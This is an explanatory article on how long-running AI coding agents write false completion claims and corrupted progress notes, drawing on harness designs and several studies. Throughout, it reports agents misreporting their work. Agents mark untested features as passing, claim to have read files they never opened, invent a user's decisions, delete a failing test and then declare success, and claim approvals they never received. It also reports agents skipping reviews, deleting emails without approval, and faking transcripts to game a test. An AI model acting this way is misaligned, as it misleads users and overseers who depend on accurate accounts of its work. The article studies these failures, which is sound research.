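# False completion claims and corrupted state in AI agents' own progress notes

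## How agents keep notes between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers now give agents jobs that last for hours or days, such as writing a whole application, and these jobs can involve more text than a model can process at once. Agents therefore keep notes on what they have built, what they have tested and what remains, and later sessions start from those notes. A false completion claim is a note that work is finished or tested when it is not. Corrupted state is the broader term for notes that no longer match the work they describe. These errors are harder for an agent to catch than for a person because the agent reading the notes usually has no memory of the work to check them against.

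### Context windows and sessions

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, the model's own replies, every file it opens and every result a tool returns. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Many other models have smaller windows, which long tasks overflow. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average output of a single run on two long benchmarks is several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold. Performance also suffers before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents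 of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

A session is one run of an agent with its own context window. When a session ends, that window is lost, and the agent starts the next session with only what was saved outside it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) mentions a project in which Claude worked across roughly 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler.

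The harness is the software that starts these sessions and gives the model tools, prompts, files and rules for starting and stopping. It has two main ways to carry information past the limit of the context window. It can shorten the history so that the same agent continues, or it can have the agent write files that a fresh session will read.

### Compaction and what it loses

Shortening the history is called compaction. When the context nears a set threshold, usually 90 to 95 percent of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarize the work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also keeps the five files it opened most recently.

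On a long task this happens many times, and the losses add up. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) formalizes the process. Let $H_t$ be the history accumulated since the last compaction, and $M_t$ the summary the model writes at compaction $t$. From then on, $M_t$ is the agent's only record of $H_t$, and the model uses it to write $M_{t+1}$. A detail missing from one summary will therefore be missing from the next, unless the agent comes across it again elsewhere. The harness could keep and use the full history instead, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that it would then have to compact the whole history again at every query.

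Salle and colleagues measured how many instructions go missing from agents' summaries. One of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program and opens with three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. The prompt for the summary had asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

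Task scores hardly changed for the two models with the largest context windows, however early the harness compacted. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that has forgotten what it built can read the code on disk, whereas a rule that existed only in the conversation is gone. This fits their sample of 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries lost 6 percent of the users' statements about what to build, but 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone and 36 percent of instructions about how to work, a category that would include "Test in the browser before you mark a feature as done."

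Losing an instruction during compaction can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17 percent of such constraints, compared with the 81 percent that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. The tests were harsher because most of the summarizing models were small or open-weight, the user stated the constraint only once, at the very start, and much of the text that followed was unrelated conversations joined together.

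An agent cannot find what its summary left out by rereading it, because errors in a summary are not detectable from the compacted context alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026). It needs a record outside the context window to compare the summary with. Some harnesses now provide one. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, keeps a complete log of events in separate storage, and an agent can fetch earlier passages from it.

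### The files in Anthropic's 2025 harness

People were already keeping notes in files on disk before anyone had measured these losses. Programmers who run several agents at once often write these files by hand. In the study behind *ParallelPilot* (2026), seven participants logged decisions and outcomes in text files, partly for themselves and partly to feed into the next session. One kept a file for each task with plans, attempts, progress and remaining work.

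In November 2025 Anthropic described a harness that makes the agent keep such files itself. The company had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop over many context windows with little more than a request to build a clone of claude.ai, its own chat site. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that much already worked and declare the job finished. Compaction did not prevent these problems, because the summaries did not always pass on clear instructions.

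The remedy splits the work between an "initializer agent", which runs once, and a "coding agent", which runs in every later session. Both are the same model with the same tools and system prompt, and they differ only in the opening request.

The initializer creates four things. A set-up script, `init.sh`, starts the application's development server, so that later sessions don't have to work out how to run the program. The progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, is a plain text log where each session records what it did. A git repository holds the code. Git is a version-control program that stores snapshots of the files, called commits, each with a short message from whoever made the change. If a change turns out badly, a session can go back to an earlier commit. The feature list is a file of requirements with a status for each. For the claude.ai clone, the initializer expanded the user's short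 request into more than 200 features and marked them all as failing.

Each entry in the list has four fields. In Anthropic's example, the `category` is "functional", meaning that the entry concerns what the program does, and the `description` is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation". The `steps` field lists how to test this as a user: go to the main interface, click the button, and check that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows its welcome state and that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The `passes` field starts as `false`, and the coding agent is instructed to change only this field in the file. Anthropic stores the file as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown document.

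The `passes` field is `false` whether a feature has not been started, has been built but not tested, or has failed its test. When the field is `true`, it doesn't show which test an agent ran, or when. Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models has a slightly more detailed sample, which marks each test as "passing", "failing" or "not_started" and ends with a tally of 150 passing out of 200, but it has no place for evidence either.

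Progress files are less structured, and their contents vary with the project. The guide's sample note for a third session lists two repairs, a failing test to investigate next and a warning against removing tests. For scientific work, Anthropic suggests recording the current status, completed tasks, known limitations, accuracy figures at key points and, most importantly, which approaches failed and why. Without a record of those failures, agents in later sessions try the same approaches again.

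### What a new session reads and does

A session in the 2025 harness opens with a fixed routine. Anthropic's article gives the start of it, and Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two of the company's staff, give the rest. In order, the agent:

1. runs `pwd`, a command that prints the current directory, because it may edit files only there;
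2. reads `claude-progress.txt` and the feature list, then the messages of the last twenty git commits;
3. runs `init.sh` to start the development server;
4. carries out a smoke test, a short check that the program starts and its basic functions work. For the chat clone, the agent opened the application in an automated browser, started a conversation, sent a message and waited for the reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first;
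5. picks one feature, the most important of those whose `passes` field is still `false`;
6. builds the feature and tries it out in the browser as a user would;
7. sets `passes` to `true` if the test succeeds, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

If unfinished features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context window.

Apart from the smoke test, almost everything the agent learns about earlier work at the start of a session comes from text that earlier sessions wrote. The agent chooses its next feature from the list entries marked `false`, so no later step sends it back to a feature marked `true` unless the smoke test happens to cover that feature.

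Newer models have made part of this design unnecessary. Anthropic needed fresh sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hurried to finish as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and in a later harness Anthropic ran its agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. That harness still used files, because its agents pass work to one another by reading and writing them. Notes also have to cover longer periods now. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until an event wakes them, do a piece of work, save information about what happened and go back to sleep, indefinitely.

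### The record and the actual state

The record is all the information an agent receives in a session about earlier work: notes, status fields, summaries, and logged actions with their results. The actual state is the true condition of the code, files and databases. The agent relies on the record to plan its actions on the actual state.

Nothing in the 2025 harness forces the agent's notes to match the actual state of the code. `passes` is text in a file, and the agent can change it whether or not anyone has carried out the steps listed just above it. The safeguard is an instruction in the prompt to mark a feature as passing only after careful testing. Git is closer to the actual state because it takes snapshots of the files themselves, but the agent writes the commit messages. An entry can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later, when a change elsewhere in the code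 breaks the feature. People face the same risk. One programmer in the *ParallelPilot* study said "I'm not looking at code" after recovering the state of a project by reading the notes.

Agents corrupt their notes in three ways. They mark work as complete without testing it properly, which Anthropic lists among the main failures in its own experiments. They record mistaken beliefs as fact, such as a wrong guess about the cause of a bug. And they change the specification, which states what to build and what counts as finished, to fit the work they have done.

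An invented example makes the untested feature concrete. A chat application has 200 features on its list, and session 12 takes up this one:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Search past conversations",
  "steps": [
    "Click the search button",
    "Type a word from an old conversation",
    "Check that the old conversation is listed",
    "Open it from the list of results"
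  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In session 12, the agent writes the server code that searches old conversations. To test it, the agent queries the server for "invoice" from the command line and gets back the two conversations that contain the word. The agent changes `passes` to `true` and adds a line to the progress file: "Search past conversations: done and tested." It has not opened the application in a browser. The page has a search button, but clicking it does nothing because no code connects it to the server.

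The agent starts session 15 as usual. It reads the progress file and the feature list, starts the server, opens a conversation, sends a message and receives a reply, all without trouble. The most important feature still marked `false` is "Export search results", which should let users save what a search finds. Search is marked as passing, so the agent builds the export on the server's existing search code. It adds an export button to the search results page, but users have no way to reach that page.

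## Marking work complete without testing it

When the agent in session 12 wrote "Search past conversations: done and tested", it made a false completion claim. An agent makes one when it records work as finished or tested although the work does not meet the specification or the agent did not run the test. The definition does not depend on why the agent made the claim, because the agent in session 15 builds on the entry in the same way whether it came from carelessness, a misreading or a lie.

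### False completion claims and overclaiming

Overclaiming is a related fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where an agent reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The paper compares the report with the agent's actions and does not consider the quality of the result. An agent can therefore overclaim about a feature that works, or make a false completion claim without overclaiming if it ran every test it mentions but the feature is still broken.

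The table applies both definitions to five versions of the search example.

| What happens | What the agent records | False completion claim? | Overclaiming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent queries the server but never opens the page. The search button does nothing. | "Done and tested", `passes: true` | Yes | Yes, if `true` stands for the listed steps |
| The button works, but the agent never tries it. | "Tested in the browser" | Yes, because the agent ran no such test | Yes |
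| The agent carries out all four steps but misreads the screen, which shows the wrong conversation. | "Tested in the browser" | Yes | No, this is an honest error |
| The agent writes the server code and does not connect the button. | "Server code for search written" | No | No, but the agent omits the gap |
| All four steps succeed in session 12. In session 20 a redesign breaks the button. | "Tested in the browser" | Not when the agent wrote it | No, the entry has gone stale |

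The dead button is a borderline case of overclaiming because the agent did test something. Whether it overclaimed depends on what `passes` means. The agent was told to test carefully first, so `true` ought to mean that it carried out the four steps listed above the field. In a plain to-do list with no steps, "done and tested" would be vaguer, and overclaiming would be hard to prove from the transcript. The completion claim would still be false, since users can't search. The agent could have avoided both faults by writing that the server returns matching conversations and that it had not tried the button.

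An agent that misreads the screen did the work it reports and had some reason to believe the result, but this kind of error can be hard to distinguish from overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and so found nothing wrong. Smyth and colleagues think it may have recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. This could be an honest error. But in the same reports, the model wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

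An omission is harder to identify because everything in the entry can be true. More careful testing in session 12 would not have helped with a stale entry, and only a new test after the redesign would reveal the problem.

### Cases from Anthropic and from developers

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, false completion claims often followed partial tests. According to the summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, Claude changed the code, sometimes tested it with unit tests or `curl` commands, and marked the feature complete without testing it from end to end. A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation, and `curl` is a command-line program that sends requests directly to a server. Both can succeed when the feature doesn't work in a browser, as happened with the query for "invoice" in session 12.

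Anthropic introduced the feature list partly to stop later sessions from declaring a half-built project finished. An agent that finds 60 of 200 entries still marked `false` can see that work remains. But the list protects the project only if its entries are accurate, and the same agent that tends to move on too early also fills them in. Anthropic describes both problems as tendencies and doesn't say how often they occur.

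Developers have run into similar problems in their own repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents coding-agent sessions from January to April 2026, logged with the developers' consent. Most went well by a language model's ratings, which gave 87.5 percent of them a success score of 50 or more. Several research groups have since searched the collection for false reports, and two of the cases they found involve files that outlast the session.

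*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organization Transluce, examined sessions from this collection. In one session, a developer had started a planning workflow. The agent was supposed to interview the developer and record the answers in a decisions file, which later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. According to Transluce, the agent reasoned after each empty answer that the developer had chosen a particular option. It then wrote the invented choices into the file and committed it. The developer, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers came from, and the agent replied that it had been "making up all the decisions". This is a clear case of overclaiming because the transcript contains no answers.

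The other case is milder because the agent had done the work and only the number it reported was wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four to-do files to the six already in a folder and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent counted again, found ten and corrected the total in `STATE.md`, a status file in the repository. In both cases the error was discovered because a person read the agent's account and found it odd.

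### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming with a job whose extent a program can check. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a folder of files, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review. There are five folders:

- a billing service to audit for security (100 files)
- an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a payments service awaiting release (221 files)
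- a set of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a software team's backlog (519 documents)

Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response action is switched off. Nothing prevents the agent from finishing, since the tools work and even the largest folder fills only 76 percent of the smallest context window among the proprietary models.

A program checks each transcript and counts a file as touched if even one line unique to that file reached the agent. If any file remains untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classifies the report as an admission if the agent discloses that it did not cover everything, an omission if the agent leaves the gap out, or an explicit overclaim if the agent states that it read files it never opened. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and explicit overclaims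 "misleading".

The study covered twelve models, eight proprietary and four open-weight, with 20 runs per model and folder. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9 percent of them, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4 percent ended in a misleading report, with explicit overclaims in 52.8 percent and omissions in 27.5 percent. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 made an explicit overclaim in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs but did not mention the untouched files in 65.9 percent.

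Some of the overclaims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had not opened 46 of them. The omissions were subtler. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but left out that it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show an agent what is in it. Claude Opus 5 was candid in another run, listing which proofs it had read and calling the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

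The planted defects show what a false report can hide.

| How the run ended | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that made explicit overclaims missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, though this ratio mixes easy and hard folders. The misses depended on what the agents had read, and the false claim did not cause them. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission does let the reader know that the work needs another look.

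In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are other agents that the main one starts to do part of the job. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to about 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. More capable models within a family were also no more honest about incomplete reviews.

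Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, whether or not the work is, but they did not test this.

The rates from these five folders don't carry over to agent work in general. The designers adjusted the folders mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made them large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler folders did not reliably bring out the behavior. The judge model sorted the reports fairly consistently. It classified each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1 percent of them. That doesn't prove the judge was right, but the count of untouched files underlying its verdicts doesn't depend on a model.

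### What agents get wrong in real sessions

Reading every file is an unusual task, so Yang and colleagues used user complaints to study what agents misreport in ordinary development. They drew on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes where an agent's behavior departed from what the developer wanted. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of those episodes. From 1,221 passages that Tang's group had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, Yang and colleagues kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories.

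| Category and subtype | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| **Overstated task success** | **69.3%** |
| A required part is missing | 32.4% |
| The work fails under a condition the agent promised to handle | 20.9% |
| The agent treats an intermediate result as proof that the whole works | 16.5% |
| **Misreported observations** | **13.3%** |
| Wrong verdict from a check | 6.2% |
| Wrong account of which actions took place | 3.8% |
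| Wrong quantity | 3.2% |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | **12.4%** |
| Unsupported cause | 7.4% |
| Incorrect technical rule | 5.0% |
| **Evidence attributed to the wrong thing** | **8.3%** |
| Wrong object, such as another page or service | 3.8% |
| Wrong version of the work | 3.5% |
| Wrong source of information | 0.9% |

Some claims belong to more than one group, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

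Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which an agent rebuilt a plugin and started it in a test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the program still hung. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

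The other kinds of overstated success also tend to follow real work. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. But the page still requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. In another session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and wrote "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user wanted updated (a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project) had not changed. Checking only the test results would not have revealed the mistake.

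Wrong accounts of which actions took place, the subtype closest to overclaiming, make up only 3.8 percent of the claims. This share may be low because the sample could include only claims that someone challenged. Users notice when a button does nothing, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent skipped 46 files.

To estimate how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues drew sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one work report from each, for a total of 435. One researcher compared every report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and a second verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 percent, and three or more in 57. They did not count a claim against the agent solely because it hadn't been tested, or if they couldn't settle whether it was accurate. They present the figure as a description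 of these 435 reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection, because each session counted once regardless of how many reports it contained.

Many of these claims were probably more of a nuisance than a disaster. When users challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

To separate nuisances from serious cases, Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff's work, for overselling, which it defines as communication that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more verified than the evidence supports. Overselling does not have to be deliberate, but the agent must have been able to give an accurate account. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe rating.

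A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases included claims that the agent's own reasoning showed it knew to be false, and invented test results, even without evidence of what the agent believed. Serious consequences included unreviewed code running in production and changes that nobody could easily undo. If an agent misread a log and believed its own claim, the case was not severe. The agent's intent affected only how severe a case was.

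The judge found overselling in 34.7 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent. In Transluce's own sessions, it found overselling in 5.7 percent and severe overselling in 0.1 percent. It also found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a review of its work without permission, in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions.

An example from the low end of the range resembles the search button case. A user reported that a link was missing from a page. The agent deployed code to add the link and listed it under "Verified working", though it could not see the page, which was behind a login. Transluce counted this as overselling but not as severe, since the user could see at a glance whether the link was in the sidebar. It also called the case borderline, because the agent had written the link into the page's code and knew that the deployment had succeeded.

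### What short reports leave out

Even a true report can leave out most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs across the 5,851 sessions of SWE-chat. In the sessions that had both, the message referred to an average of 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, but it means a reader usually can't tell from the report how the agent tested something. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in a session from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

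Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift toward what the agent had planned to do. They turned the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. For any two sequences, $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. They then calculated

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

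where $|R|$ is the length of the report's sequence. The result is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the actions. Its median was zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). This would fit an agent that planned to edit the code and run the tests, ran out of time for the tests, and reported both. The measure is too coarse to show that, however. It compares types of action, typically for only four claims, and cannot tell whether any of them is false.

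Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did try to count false claims. They used a language model to check each claim in the reports against the log, and it labeled 35.3 percent unsupported. They then judged 99 of the claims by hand and agreed with the model on only 56 percent, which is little better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185). The model was lenient, labeling 67 percent of the sample as supported, while the researchers found support for 36 percent. The 35.3 percent figure is therefore too unreliable to support a conclusion, and the researchers draw none from it.

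In one case from the human check, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which every command it ran was a text search through the test files. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request but had only inspected the results of automatic checks and read some files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think that agents may well have believed such claims, and that they skipped the step that would have confirmed them.

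### Failed tasks that agents report as successes

Benchmarks with automatic checks can show whether finished work is right even when the transcript does not, because a program inspects the database after the agent stops. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used two such benchmarks to study "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the actual state shows that it did not. This is close to a false completion claim, except that Advani looked only at failed tasks, so a feature that works but that nobody tested would not count.

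In the first benchmark, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests. An agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani classified the final messages of 1,730 failed runs by their wording, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as false successes and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as honest failures. Human reviewers checked 200 runs and agreed with the classification in 91.5 percent of them. False successes made up 45 percent of the failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks. Across the benchmark, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which used its long reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

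The share was only 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the service. This may discourage or correct false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only area with this arrangement and also differs from the others in other ways.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, resembles a feature list more closely. Agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, music and payments, then write "success" or "fail" in a status field themselves. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8 percent had the status "success". The share fell from 88.2 percent on the easiest tasks to 70.1 percent on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had usually stopped early, averaging 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

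The 75.8 percent figure comes from a narrow selection. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, so their status showed nothing about how the agents judged their own work. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Including the two designs would raise the rate, while counting the runs without a status as failures with no false claim would lower it. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are also old by now.

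### Why the rates range from 2 to 80 percent

Much of the spread comes from what each study divides by. In the table, the second and fifth rates follow from the published counts.

| Source | Behavior | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani | Status "success" | Failed AppWorld runs with a status | 75.8% |
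| Advani | Claim of success | Failed customer-service runs | 35.6% |
| Advani | Claim of success on a failed task | All customer-service runs | 6.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% |

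Advani's customer-service agents failed fewer than one task in five, so a behavior found in a third of their failures appears in only 6 percent of their runs. Someone deciding whether to trust a report needs to know how often tasks reported as successes have failed, and none of these rates gives that directly.

The 34.7 and 1.8 percent figures come from the same SWE-chat sessions and differ because of severity. The higher figure may be more relevant to a progress file, because Transluce's threshold reflects harm visible in a single transcript. Session 12 would fall well below that threshold, since the agent deployed nothing and had a real test result to go on. The harm appears three sessions later, when the agent builds an export button on a page that nobody can open.

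The kind of work and the people supervising it also matter. With the same judge and rules, overselling was about six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Transluce doesn't explain the difference, and the two groups may have used different models for different tasks. Most of the SWE-chat sessions Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The models in OverclaimBench are more recent and did badly, but they were tested on long reviews meant to be demanding.

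The two rates near 35 percent from SWE-chat partly support each other, since people produced one and a language model the other. But Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session, while Transluce's judge looked at everything the agent told the user and counted a claim even if the agent corrected it later. Transluce also counted a statement such as "tests pass" whenever the transcript contained no test run. Model judges can also be unreliable at this task, as the failed check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich shows. False or unsupported claims seem to have been common in these sessions, perhaps occurring in about a third of them, but the exact share is quite uncertain.

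Most of the evidence concerns final messages to users, and none of these studies measures progress files. Transluce's judge also read commit messages and documentation, which later sessions see, but Transluce gives no separate rate for them. AppWorld's status field is the most similar to `passes`, though it covers one short task and no later agent relies on it. None of the researchers took a feature list from a real project, carried out the steps for every entry marked `true` and counted how many failed.

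The rate could be lower in feature lists than in messages to users, because each list specifies the steps to test. It could also be higher, or the errors could last longer, because there may be nobody reading the lists. In the cases that Yang and colleagues classified, the problem surfaced only after a user objected. If the agent in session 12 had told a user that search was ready, the user would probably have clicked the button.

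## Why agents pass their own work, and what a separate checker changes

In the 2025 harness, the agent that writes the search code also decides whether search works and records its verdict in the feature list. The harness doesn't require an outside check, such as a user clicking the dead search button. Researchers and developers have suggested several reasons why agents tend to judge their own work "done", and some have tried giving the decision to another agent or to a program.

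### Proposed causes

Agents tend to grade their own work generously. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which agents confidently praised their own output when a person would have found it plainly mediocre. The effect was strongest in visual design, where no test can determine whether a layout is good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results. Rajasekaran gives no rates. Authorship may not be the cause of the leniency, because a separate model was also generous toward model-written work, and in the proof review by Smyth and colleagues, models approved a faulty proof they had not written.

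Some agents stop early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to hurry to finish as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this because the agent never got a clean start. Starting a fresh session did, but fresh sessions use extra tokens and time, and they make the handoff notes more important.

Context anxiety explains unfinished work better than it explains false entries, because an agent that stops early can still record what it left undone. It also doesn't explain the OverclaimBench results, since even the largest folder fit in the proprietary models' context windows.

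A third cause is that agents accept an easier test in place of the real one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a series of programming requests from the histories of 140 real projects. After each request, a program ran the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw. The agents wrote their own tests and submitted the work once these passed, but passing them barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Its tests may also miss errors outside the code it meant to change. According to a model that classified the failures, nine of the ten agents failed most often by breaking something the request had not asked them to touch.

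Training may also favor the claim over the work. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could produce overclaiming:

- **Specification gaming.** The grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report. An agent that admits a gap then scores lower than one that hides it, so training penalizes the admission.
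- **Goal misgeneralization.** The training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports. Doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward, and the difference appears only later, on long tasks where the work is expensive and the claim is still cheap.

Many training systems also give each run a single score, so when a run succeeds, training reinforces any false statements in it along with everything else.

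Some evidence supports the first account. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models still ended in a misleading report. Nobody can compare these models with untreated versions, so the training may have helped, but it did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues point to a more direct case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to simulate the software that agents act on. It began inserting assurances of success into the simulated tool output, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the simulation more accurate.

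### Whether agents know that their reports mislead

Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming leaves this question open. An agent that overclaims had the contrary evidence in its context but may not have used it, as perhaps happened with the faulty proof. Losing track of a few files is less likely to explain the reviews as a whole, because agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

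Some false claims are harder to explain as honest mistakes. In one of Transluce's cases, an agent was updating a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then declared the integration tests converted. In other sessions, agents claimed approval that review agents had not given.

An incident involving OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence of intent, though the setting was unusual. The agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test of their hacking ability. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool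 calls.

Lie detectors for language models can't yet reliably tell whether an agent has misjudged its work or knows its report is false. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog notes that earlier detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, and it cites an argument by Smith and colleagues that strategic deception is fundamentally hard to distinguish from a reflexive response. A detector that scores assertions would also miss omissions, which are a large share of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. The distinction affects the remedy, because a better test may be enough for an agent that honestly misjudges its work, but an agent that knows its report is false may also tamper with the test.

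### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

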